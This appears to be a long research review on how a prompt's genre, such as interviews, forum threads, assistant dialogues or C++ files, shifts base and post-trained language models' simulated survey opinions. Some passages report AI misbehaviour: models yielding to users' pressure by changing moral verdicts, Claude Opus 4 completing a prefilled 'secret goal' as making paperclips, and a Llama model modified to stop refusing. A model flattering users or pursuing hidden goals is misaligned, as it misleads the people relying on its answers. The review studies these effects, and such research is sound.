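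These gains may not be due to the interview form, because the long interviews also differ from Anthology's stories in other ways. There were about four times as many interviews to choose from, they were longer, and a second model had checked them. Kang and colleagues varied these factors separately for one base model, Mistral-Small, on the survey about the other side's ratings.

Simulated answers matched people's real answers more closely when there were more interviews to choose from and when the interviews were longer. Raising the number of questions from one to ten increased the average length from 598 to 2,107 words and improved the match. But every extra question also adds a turn, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of the interview form. Testing the same ten answers joined into an essay, with the interviewer's questions removed, would separate the two.

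Checking for consistency reduced the distance from real answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. The checker rejected contradictions about the narrator's life, but it also rejected computer code, remarks from other speakers and text that had drifted away from the interview. One base model, asked for a life story, ended up crediting the performers of some hurdy-gurdy music. A document with credits and web code in it barely resembles an interview, so part of the benefit may come from preserving the genre rather than from keeping the narrator's story consistent.

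A short interview is evidently not enough by itself, since the one placed before the Psych-201 transcripts barely changed the predictions.

### Interviews compared with instructions

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared the interview format with other ways of assigning a persona. A direct prompt might begin "You are a Hispanic woman", while a third-person prompt might begin "Think of a Hispanic woman". In the interview version, an interviewee states their gender and race in reply to questions. The researchers also varied whether the prompt named the group, gave it as a category and value, or hinted at it with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

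The five models, all post-trained, were two versions of Llama 3, two of OLMo 2, and Gemma 3. They wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 demographic groups, each combining one of five racial or ethnic groups with one of three genders. They also answered 100 Pew questions as members of eight of these groups.

The interview form made the self-descriptions less stereotyped in all five models. They contained fewer of the words, such as "heritage" and "resilience", that Lutz and colleagues found much more often for one group than for White or male personas. When the prompt explicitly described a Hispanic persona and gave the role directly, OLMo-2-32B wrote 72 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview version. For the smaller Llama model, the share rose from 8 percent to 13 percent in the interview version.

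On the Pew questions, the interview form brought four of the five models closer to the real groups' answers than the direct form did, by 0.006 to 0.019. These gains were small, given that random answers were 0.25 away from the groups' answers. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, did not improve significantly. In 88 percent of cases it put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on one option, while every real group's answers were far more spread out. The answer options stayed in a fixed order, so label bias could account for some of the differences.

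The interview form also had a drawback. Two of the models often refused to write a self-description or described themselves as AI, and interviews generally made this more common. For some groups, Gemma did one or the other every time.

Lutz and colleagues wrote each prompt in two ways. The second version of the interview replaced "Interviewer" and "Interviewee" with "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Averaged across all the prompt types, the second wording changed the distance from people's answers by at most 0.006. This average includes the direct and third-person prompts, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the labels matter.

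These results are weak evidence about base models. The interview was part of a user's message to an assistant, placed between a statement that the model was an interviewee and a request for a reply in a particular data format. For a base model, the interview would be the document itself. A base model also hasn't been trained to follow instructions like "You are a Hispanic woman", so the interview format would be compared with a different baseline.

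The closest comparisons using base models had the opposite result. Kang and colleagues presented the same demographic facts as questions and answers, a first-person biography and a second-person biography. Across five base models, three surveys and two parties, the question-and-answer version was furthest from people's answers in 19 of 30 comparisons and closest in only five. In the Anthology results, it did worse than the biography in five of six comparisons. Many of these comparisons share a model or a survey, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. A list of questions about income and education may also look more like a form than a conversation, although Lutz and colleagues class such lists as interviews. Still, these results provide no evidence that simply turning facts into questions and answers helps a base model match people's answers.

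### What people tell an interviewer

People answer some sensitive questions differently when someone is listening. They tend to report less drug use, and more voting and churchgoing, to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. The interviewer's identity can also matter. Americans have given different answers about race to Black and White interviewers. Someone who is glad that churches are emptying might tick "very good for society" on a private form, but say "neither good nor bad" to an interviewer who could be devout.

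A base model could in principle learn how people's answers to interviewers differ from their private answers by training on text of both kinds, but it may not see much of either. Published interviews are mostly by journalists, whose subjects are speaking to the public as well as to the interviewer. Individual respondents' completed private questionnaires rarely appear online.

None of these interview experiments tests whether base models reproduce the effect an interviewer has on people's answers. In the data from Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3's answers indicated slightly more churchgoing than people's did but slightly less voting. Even a consistent pattern would not have shown an interviewer effect, because GPT-3 never answered the same questions on a private form. The census study used an interview prompt but measured entropy, which can hide a change in which answer a model prefers. Base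 models often did not react to changes in wording as people do, so there is little reason to assume that they react to an interviewer as people do.

The 2016 election study could help test whether a base model has learned how interviewers affect people's answers, because some of its respondents answered face to face and others online. A researcher could give the model the same backgrounds in two documents, an interview transcript and a web form completed in private, and average the results over different orders of the answer options. If the model had learned the human effect, the transcript should raise claims of voting and churchgoing by roughly as much as a real interviewer does, without changing answers about age or home state. If all the answers changed, a different mix of authors or a change in label bias would be a more likely explanation. The researcher could also vary the interviewer,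 by having someone from a parish newsletter and someone from a secular society ask the same respondent the religion question in the same words.

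## Forum threads

Unlike interviewees, forum users choose both the topic and whether to post, and people who don't post leave no text for a model to learn from. Users don't have to reply even when the thread title is a question, as it is in the religion item.

### Who posts

A small minority writes most of the political text on social media. *A small group of prolific users* (Hughes, 2019) describes a Pew analysis of Twitter from June 2018 to June 2019. Six percent of American adults with public accounts wrote 73 percent of the tweets about national politics, and the median user wrote none. The average prolific user therefore wrote about 42 times as many political tweets as the average user outside the group, so the invented forum's multipliers of 24 and 8 are plausible. The prolific users also had stronger views. Fifty-five percent called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared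 with 28 percent of users who didn't tweet about politics.

Those figures are old, but a more recent experiment on Reddit found the same imbalance. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) admitted 520 Americans to six private forums and started discussions of 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 people ever commented, averaging 17 comments each, and one wrote 114. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent, but those of them who did comment tended to comment more than other commenters.

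Silence also depends on which side someone is on. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit. Members who thought most of the community disagreed with them stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time, and minority opinions were half as likely to be posted as majority ones. If 58.6 percent of a community holds the majority view, that difference alone would raise the majority's share of the posts to

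(2 × 58.6) / (2 × 58.6 + 41.4) = 74 percent.

On r/politics, a very large forum for American political news, 58.6 percent of active members are liberal and 74.4 percent of links go to liberal-leaning outlets. The close match is probably partly coincidence, since an outlet's politics may differ from the poster's and the forum accepts links only from approved outlets.

Seemingly in contrast, Oswald and colleagues found that among people who commented at all, those who felt furthest from the group's views commented most. Both results can be true if few dissenters comment but those few comment often. A base model learns from the comments, so one dissenter who comments often can influence it more than twenty who stay silent.

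Moderators delete some of what people write, and a post deleted before anyone copies the page never reaches a training set. In a survey, Zhao and colleagues found that members were less likely to share minority opinions in communities with stricter moderation. They had expected active moderation to make dissenters more comfortable. A survey can't show that the moderation was the cause, however.

### Forum name, title, opening post and position

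Each part of a thread gives the model evidence about who will write next. The thread versions below are invented, and the last column is a prediction.

| Part of the thread | One version | Another version | Likely next writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum name | A board for people who have left religion | A parish noticeboard | A former believer, or a churchgoer |
| Thread title | The religion item, as a question | "Our church closes on Sunday" | Someone with a theory, or someone offering sympathy |
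| Opening post | A student wants views for a sociology essay | A pastor asks where everyone has gone | A patient explainer, or a lapsed parishioner |
| Reply position | Directly under the opening post | Under a comment that reads "good riddance" | Anyone interested in the question, or someone provoked by the comment |

The second title also replaces the question, so a researcher who wants to keep the item's wording should vary only the other parts.

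It is uncertain how strongly a base model responds to a forum's name. In the MeCo experiments, a site's address changed small base models' answers. But *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) found that base models did not respond consistently to prompts for left-wing, unbiased or right-wing news, while most instruction-tuned models did. That study used news prompts rather than forum threads, but its result is a reason to check whether a forum's name changes the model's answers before attributing an opinion to the forum.

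The meaning of a reply can depend on the comment it answers. In a thread about the decline of religion, "Yes, exactly" supports the decline if it answers "good riddance" and opposes it if it answers "this breaks my heart". A scorer that reads only the reply will get at least one of these wrong.

A comment's position in a thread can also identify its writer. Kang's Reddit prompts for base models contain the thread's title, the opening post and the earlier comments, each with a username, and end with the username of whoever writes next. If that username is the original poster's, the prompt already contains the writer's opinion, while a username new to the thread leaves a much wider range of possible writers. The prompts omit the forum's name, so the model has to infer the community from the conversation.

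On many forums, votes also affect the order of replies, so the first reply on a saved page may be the most popular rather than the earliest. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found that Reddit's AI search tool strongly favors comments that are already prominent and that reply directly to the opening post. The tool's summaries would therefore be a poor standard for checking whether a base model reproduces the full range of opinion in a thread.

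### The form of a thread and the views already in it

The forum version of the religion item at the start already contains two replies. Whoever writes those replies can influence the result, which makes it easy to mistake their influence for an effect of the forum. Testing four documents would separate the two. These probabilities of a "yes" are invented:

| Document | No opinions yet | Two earlier comments welcome the decline |
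|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Forum thread | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The plain survey record and the enthusiastic thread differ by 28 points, of which 13 come from the form of the thread and 15 from the comments. Comparing only those two documents would therefore overstate the effect of genre. The same comments add only 6 points in the survey record, where they might appear as remarks from earlier respondents. The full test would also need comments that deplore the decline, and mixed comments in both orders. Earlier comments won't necessarily move the answer towards the opinion they express, because people often reply in order to object.

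No published study appears to have given a base model questionnaire items as forum posts, so the real numbers for this table are unknown. The closest work on threads, *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), simulated comments in Reddit's pro-Trump and pro-Clinton communities from 2016. It reports that the opening post's party alignment had little influence on that of the generated comments. It did not test base models or include a survey version for comparison.

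### Training on a community's text

An older study, *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), provides evidence that a model can learn opinions from a community's writing. The researchers further trained one copy of GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters, on about 4.8 million tweets by Republicans and another copy on the same number by Democrats. They identified each user's party from the politicians the user followed. Each copy then completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative.

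The test was to predict which party's supporters felt warmer towards each of 30 people and groups in a 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies. With the best prompt, 97 percent of predictions were correct. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70 percent. The original GPT-2 scored 72 to 77 percent when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent. Curie, a larger base model from the GPT-3 family, reached 93 percent with the same kind of label and no extra training.

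A much simpler method, which searched each party's tweets for the person's surname or the group's name and averaged the sentiment of the results, also reached 93 percent. The best trained models beat it by only about one item out of 30. They may have been doing something similar to a search, because 65 percent of the Republican model's completions and 70 percent of the Democratic model's were copies of tweets in the training data. The models also only had to identify which party was warmer, which is much easier than predicting how many people hold a view.

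Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and from news outlets. They measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10. Most of the shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. RoBERTa fills in blanks rather than continuing text, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here.

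The test prompts in this study looked nothing like Reddit. RoBERTa, for instance, had to fill the gap in "I … with this statement." Training on a community's text changes a model's weights, so it can change the answers in any kind of document, including a survey record. A prompt in the community's format doesn't change the weights, only which authors are likely in that one document. It can't bring out opinions the model never learned, which may be why a party label affected GPT-2 so much less than it affected Curie. Neither study therefore shows what would happen if a researcher put the religion item in a thread.

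### Different words, same opinion

Kang had base and post-trained models write eight versions of the next comment for each of 1,024 real Reddit exchanges. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight comments were distinct in meaning. MAUVE compares the whole collection of generated comments with the comments people actually wrote, and a score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

| Model | Distinct comments, base | Distinct comments, post-trained | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, post-trained |
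|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The base models did better throughout, though the two kinds of model again had different prompts. When a post-trained Qwen3-14B picked one of several comments by the Mistral base model without rewriting it, the number of distinct comments was still 5.4.

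Comments can differ widely in wording but express the same opinion. Eight comments on the religion item could all welcome the decline, each citing a different grievance, such as tax exemptions, boring sermons or a cruel headmaster. They would score as highly diverse. A measure of textual similarity may also treat "this is good for society" and "this is bad for society" as similar, because they share nearly all their words.

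### Comments that take no side

Even careful readers struggle to classify a comment's stance. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers about Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines. The researchers labelled the tweets themselves and agreed well when at least one labeller was very confident. Neither labeller was very confident about 61 percent of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on those was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. For example, exhausted parents complained about homeschooling, but many of them supported the lockdowns.

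The labels almost never identified the people who were neutral in the survey, although 44 percent of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37 percent on lockdowns. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tend to tweet only after making up their minds. Excluding neutral answers, about 30 percent of the users whose tweets seemed to favor masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey. Some had changed their minds in between, but a person's answers to two surveys matched more often than their survey answer and tweet did, however long the gap. A base model's opinions could therefore differ from a poll of forum users even if the model imitated those users' posts perfectly.

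Discarding comments without a clear stance makes this worse. In Pew's survey, 22 percent of people thought the decline of organized religion was good, 42 percent thought it was bad and 35 percent said neither. If a model reproduced these opinions exactly but the classifier discarded every neutral comment, the result would be 34 percent good and 66 percent bad. If people who thought the decline was bad also tended to share memories of church instead of stating a view, and the classifier discarded half of that group's comments, "good" would rise to 51 percent.

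Both older studies have a version of this problem. Feng and colleagues filtered out responses that their stance detector was unsure about. The detector was 97 percent accurate, but only on responses with clear stances, and GPT-2 often didn't provide one. Given the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, it wrote about women entrepreneurs and not hiring a white male. Jiang and colleagues kept neutral completions in their average but scored sentiment, which works for "Joe Biden is the" but much less well for the religion item. Someone who writes "The church ruined my childhood" is expressing negative sentiment but probably welcomes falling church attendance.

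Reporting a range is more honest than dropping the unclear cases. In 90 of the 200 invented continuations described earlier, the writer welcomed the decline, and in 40 the writer changed the subject to the history of Methodism. The share in favor is 45 percent if none of those 40 writers would have welcomed the decline, and 65 percent if all of them would have.

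## Dialogues with an AI assistant

A conversation between a person and a chatbot looks much like an interview, with "User:" or "Assistant:" in front of each turn. If the user asks the religion item and the text stops after "Assistant:", a base model has to predict the assistant's reply. That reply may have come from a real chatbot, but a novelist or a researcher could equally have made it up. "Assistant" could even mean a human secretary.

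Developers who want a base model to act as a helpful assistant therefore give it more context. Anthropic's post on *the persona selection model* mentions a 2021 method that puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, though the model is still only continuing a document.

### Whether released assistants' opinions come with the format

Recent web text includes conversations with ChatGPT and other AI assistants. A base model trained on it may have learned how those assistants answer questions about religion, and a prompt written as an assistant dialogue might lead it to give similar answers. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

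*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in two public collections of pretraining text, the Pile and Dolma. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs in Dolma, but is roughly 9,500 to 17,500 times as frequent in the post-training data used for comparison. Phrases that report a chatbot's words, such as "the chatbot said", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. The Pile dates from 2020 and Dolma from 2023, so these counts don't show what is in the pretraining data of a base model from 2026.

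*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, put 100 harmful requests to three base models in a chat layout and counted replies that began with phrases like "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Two of the three base models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's output. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, but it still refused about half the time. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the newer models' refusals often read like a chatbot's. The post leaves open whether this difference in style comes from ChatGPT transcripts or from the newer models' greater ability.

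A comment under the post gives cleaner evidence from Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, which presumably didn't contain the words "as an AI language model". Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt had only "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and all of them when the prompt began by describing an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Some of its refusals were only claims of not understanding the request, but the description still had a much larger effect than the labels.

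Some developers also deliberately include assistant-like text in pretraining data. The Qwen2 technical report says that the pretraining data included instruction data and text generated with earlier Qwen models. A model released as a base model may therefore have been trained on more assistant-like text than the name suggests.

The best evidence that chatbot transcripts can carry opinions comes from post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) further trained base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each reply. On immigration, the probability of a neutral stance from Llama-3-3B rose by 38 points with WildChat and by 1 point with Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality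 came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations. However, the transcripts were concentrated in this training, and nobody knows whether the ones scattered across the web are enough to have the same effect.

A researcher could check this by giving the religion item to base models from before and after ChatGPT, in both a survey record and an assistant dialogue. If the newer models have absorbed the opinions of released assistants, their answers should shift towards those assistants' answers much more in the dialogue than in the survey record.

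### Steering a base model towards the assistant

If a base model isn't imitating a particular chatbot, it may draw on other kinds of speaker. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for these speakers inside the network. They had post-trained models answer 240 questions in the roles of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and also as the default assistant. For each role they averaged the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the reply. The "assistant axis" is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the characters. Steering means adding a multiple of this axis to the activations while a model writes, which pushes the model towards the assistant or away from it.

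Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Because base models aren't trained to take turns, each one completed an opening such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized every completion in a few words, then sorted the summaries under eight to ten broad labels. When a speaker listed many traits, only the first three counted.

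Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and more speakers who called themselves friendly or kind. In both models, far fewer speakers described a religious or spiritual purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that post-training later adds the idea of being an AI.

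The loss of religious speakers under steering may bear on the religion item. If an assistant dialogue moves a base model in the same direction as steering does, the author mix should contain fewer devout people. But a therapist can also be devout, and the experiment changed the network's activations directly, without using a dialogue or asking an opinion question.

### A character selected or a character built

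The steering results fit Anthropic's view that post-training selects and refines a character the model had already learned. The persona selection post also gives evidence that fictional machines contribute to that character. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning was prefilled with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The post calls it very unlikely that post-training taught Claude this. The views on religion that a base model expresses after "Assistant:" could likewise come partly from robots in novels.

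*LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on this view, places more emphasis on how little there was to select from. It argues that the first proper chatbot had no training data about its own persona. Most developers wanted something cheerful, helpful and unlikely to embarrass the company, and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. A further objection is that people learn who they are partly by reflecting on their own past behavior, rather than just choosing from a fixed stock of personalities. An AI system that could do the same might develop a self-image that matches no character in its pretraining text.

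The disagreement affects how well a base model's answer after "Assistant:" predicts what the released assistant will say. If post-training mostly selects a character the base model can already produce, the answer is a rough preview. If post-training mostly builds a new character, the answer is a guess, because that character doesn't exist yet.

### Yielding to the user across 741 checkpoints

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) allows a partial check because it tracks sycophancy from early pretraining to release. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit the user when the user has offered no new evidence. The study tested 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, from 30 lines of model development, including 504 from pretraining.

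In each trial, the user tells a short story in the first person, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and ran every story with both verdicts. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again, and the assistant gives a second verdict. The measure of capitulation is

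P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark).

Subtracting the second term matters because, at the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark alone.

The main results use plain "User:" and "Assistant:" lines, which base models can read, instead of each released model's special chat markers. An early checkpoint might give verdicts without understanding the story, so Huang and Cai screened the checkpoints on 102 stories with clear answers. To qualify, a checkpoint had to lean more towards "wrong" for a clearly wrong story than for a clearly acceptable one in at least 80 percent of pairs. Checkpoints they added later also had to respond correctly to "not wrong" and "not acceptable" at least 80 percent of the time. The charts mark the checkpoints that failed.

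Most of the models capitulated before any post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the capitulation score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when developers introduced instruction data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its earliest available checkpoint. Apertus 8B's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, but the base model scored only 0.10, and the score rose to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Instruction data probably caused the jump in OLMo, but it doesn't always have that effect, and Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated the cause.

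The base models were a poor guide to which stories the released models would yield on. After adjusting for verdicts that changed without pressure, a base model's pattern of yielding across stories explained a median of 3 percent of the remaining variation in its released version's pattern. Assistants built on the same base model can also differ widely from each other. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant, though both were built on Llama 3.1 8B.

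In a test using a single message with no earlier verdict, the OLMo-3 7B base model's probability of answering "wrong" was 84 percentage points higher when the user called the action wrong and not acceptable than when the user said the reverse. A researcher who introduces the religion item with a friendly remark, such as "I'm glad the churches are emptying", may therefore mostly measure the effect of that remark.

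Huang and Cai also retold the exchange as a narrative with the same content, either addressed to "you" or about someone called Alex. Every post-trained checkpoint they tested this way capitulated less than it did in the dialogue. In both the base and released versions of OLMo-3 7B, the pattern across stories also changed, with correlations between the two forms ranging from −0.30 to 0.47.

### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

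To study what post-training did to a model's opinions, researchers can show the base and post-trained versions identical text. In one example, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives both versions of Mistral Small a conversation with a chatbot and has each write the user's next message. The real user had written "What version are you". The base version wrote "How can we make you the me?" and the post-trained version wrote "What can you do?"

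Identical text still doesn't put the two versions in the same position. A post-trained model has practised the assistant's role at length, while for a base model an assistant dialogue is one possible document among many. The obvious alternative is to give each version its usual format, but then the model and the document change together. Even a small adjustment has this problem. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" to their questions for base models only, so part of any change from the base model's stance could come from that one word. (Their contrast between WildChat and Alpaca survives, because both versions started from the same base model.)

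A two-by-two design avoids the choice by giving each model both documents. The numbers below are invented probabilities of a "yes" to the religion item.

| | Survey record | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54: its prediction of a respondent's answer | 0.62: its prediction of an AI assistant's answer, before training in that role |
| Post-trained model | 0.56: its prediction of a respondent's answer, after post-training | 0.80: the assistant's answer in its trained role |

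Post-training explains only part of the 26-point difference between the base model's answer in its usual format (0.54) and the post-trained model's answer in its own (0.80). In the full table, the dialogue format alone moves the base model by 8 points, and post-training moves the answer in the survey record by 2. The remaining 16 points appear only when the post-trained model answers as an assistant. On these numbers, post-training mainly changed the assistant's opinion and hardly changed the model's picture of the public. If the answer in the survey record had also moved by 20 points, post-training would have substantially changed that picture too.

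All four cells should use the same scoring method, wording and rotation of answer options. The dialogue should also use either a fixed description of the assistant or none, since a description affected Pythia's results. Chat markers, which the Psych-201 researchers left out for both kinds of model, should have a separate column.

Huang and Cai measured capitulation on true-or-false claims with plain labels and with chat markers, and their results fill in part of such a table.

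| Model | Format | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Plain labels | 0.39 | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Chat markers | 0.26 | 0.49 | +0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Plain labels | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Chat markers | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

For OLMo, the apparent effect of post-training doubles when chat markers are used, almost entirely because the markers change the base model's responses. For Llama, the format makes almost no difference. Both formats are assistant dialogues, so results from a survey record might well differ more.

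### SimBench and the questions that divide people

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of base and post-trained models as simulators of human groups, gave the two kinds of model different prompts. It tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and personality tests. A score of 100 means a model matched the human answers exactly, and 0 means it did no better than an even split across the options.

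The researchers began every prompt by telling the model that it was a group of people with certain shared characteristics. For base models, they then added the question, an instruction to answer with one of the options and no explanation, and the cue "Answer: (", and measured the probabilities of the option letters. They asked post-trained models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, rather than to pick an answer as a respondent would.

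Large post-trained models did better overall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, compared with 15.9 for the best base model, OLMo-2-32B. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. But the gain shrank steadily as human answers became more evenly spread, and it disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8 (a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question). Above that point, the base models were closer to the human answers. Pew's results for the religion item are well within that range, with a normalized entropy of 0.94.

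Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards a single best answer and so narrows the range of a model's responses. They estimate that post-training adds 6.5 points directly, probably by improving instruction-following, and subtracts 1.7 points by making answers less varied.

Evenly split answers explain at least some of the base models' success. As in the census study, a model that splits its answers evenly comes close to the human answers on divisive questions, even if it has learned nothing about people. Some of the base models were close to this. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2, barely better than an even split, while its post-trained version scored 16.6.

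The scoring method matters as much as the training. When Hu and colleagues scored post-trained models by the probabilities of their option letters, as they had scored base models, every one they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. Asking base models to forecast percentages as well would complete the comparison of both kinds of model under both methods. It would also show whether base models can estimate how divided people are or merely spread probability across the options.

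## Experiments that change the format and keep the question

SimBench gave base and post-trained models different prompts and scored them in different ways, so it can't show the effect of the prompt alone. A test of genre should keep the model, the question and the scoring method fixed and change only the form of the document. The 2023 study by Kovač and colleagues comes closest, although most of its documents were computer files.

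### Personal values in chat, LaTeX and C++

Kovač and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, two questionnaires designed for people. In one, respondents read descriptions of people, such as a man who likes thinking up new ideas, and rate how much they resemble each person on a six-point scale. The answers yield scores for ten personal values, including benevolence, tradition and power. The other measures six cultural values, such as individualism.

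The researchers presented every question in five formats: a chat message, Python code, C++ code, a TOML settings file, and a page in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in scientific papers. The Python version stores the question as text, lists the lettered answers in a lookup table, and stops where the programmer would type the letter of an answer. The researchers recorded the valid letter the model was most likely to produce next, and repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the options.

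The format significantly changed all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. The table shows some of the changes relative to the chat version, measured as Cohen's d. The last row gives the correlation between the model's priorities among the ten values in each format and in chat, where 1 would mean no change.

| Personal value | C++ | Python | LaTeX | TOML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −4.00 | −3.09 | −1.36 | −0.87 |
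| Universalism | −3.58 | −2.50 | −0.97 | −0.45 |
| Self-direction | −5.31 | −3.93 | −1.81 | −1.73 |
| Achievement | +2.32 | +1.83 | +0.28 | +0.35 |
| Power | +5.86 | +3.32 | +1.40 | −0.27 |
| Correlation with chat | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Kovač and colleagues compare these figures with studies of people, where the largest change was 0.53, even over eight years of early adulthood. This comparison overstates the model's change, because Cohen's d divides a change by the typical spread of the scores. In people, the spread comes from differences between individuals, while here it comes from reshuffling the options for a single model. If the spread were 1 point among people and 0.1 points across reshuffles, the same half-point change would give a d of 0.5 for the people and 5 for the model. The figures still show that switching from chat to C++ moved several values much further than reshuffling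 the options usually did.

It is less clear that C++ gave GPT-3.5 a different set of values. In a chat, a polite assistant would presumably score high on benevolence and low on power. If the C++ layout made the model ignore the content of the options, averaging over the 50 orders would pull every value towards the middle of the scale. Benevolence would fall, power would rise, and the correlation with the chat version would be close to zero, which is roughly what happened. Checking whether the model's choices followed the options' letters or their wording would help distinguish confusion from a change of values.

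The researchers repeated the format test on five more post-trained models but no base models. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.4 for the original GPT-3.5 and between 0.38 and 0.97 for the others. As with the interviews that Lutz and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 received even the C++ program inside a user's message, whereas a base model would continue the program as if a programmer were writing it.

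### A paragraph about a table

The same study found that unrelated text before a question could also shift GPT-3.5's values. Its universalism scores after a conversation about a joke and after one about a poem differed by a Cohen's d of 4.33. Opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on musical genres had smaller effects, and the model's priorities after any two of them correlated at 0.77 or more.

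D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, extended this to political statements and free-text answers. They placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement in the political compass test and had the model write its opinion. The 18 articles covered six household objects, six musical genres and six American presidents. For each article they tried ten phrasings of the request and four additions that pressed the model to take a side. A second model classified the replies, and its labels matched a human reader's on 91 percent of a sample of 200.

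The main results come from a version of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B modified to stop it refusing. On scales from −10 to 10, the paragraph about Donald Trump moved the model 5.25 points to the right on economics and 3.01 points towards authoritarian positions on social questions. The paragraph about tables (the furniture) moved it 1.19 points to the right on economics, which is about how far apart the test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on economics in 2016. The paragraph about gospel music moved the social score by 1.46 points, while those about jazz, hip-hop and reggae had no significant effect.

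Some replies suggest how this happens. After the paragraph about heavy metal, the model sometimes wrote as a metalhead. After the one about sinks, one reply began, "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends), I don't have personal beliefs". The model apparently inferred an author from the text and, with no person implied, wrote as the sink.

The paragraphs about the six objects all moved the average economic score to the right, though only four of the shifts were statistically significant. Cups, plates and bottles have no obvious political leaning in common, so the encyclopedic opening itself may have had some effect. But the jazz paragraph was just as encyclopedic and changed almost nothing. The experiment used only one paragraph per subject, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how Wikipedia describes it. Describing the same table in a diary and in a furniture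 catalogue would help separate the two.

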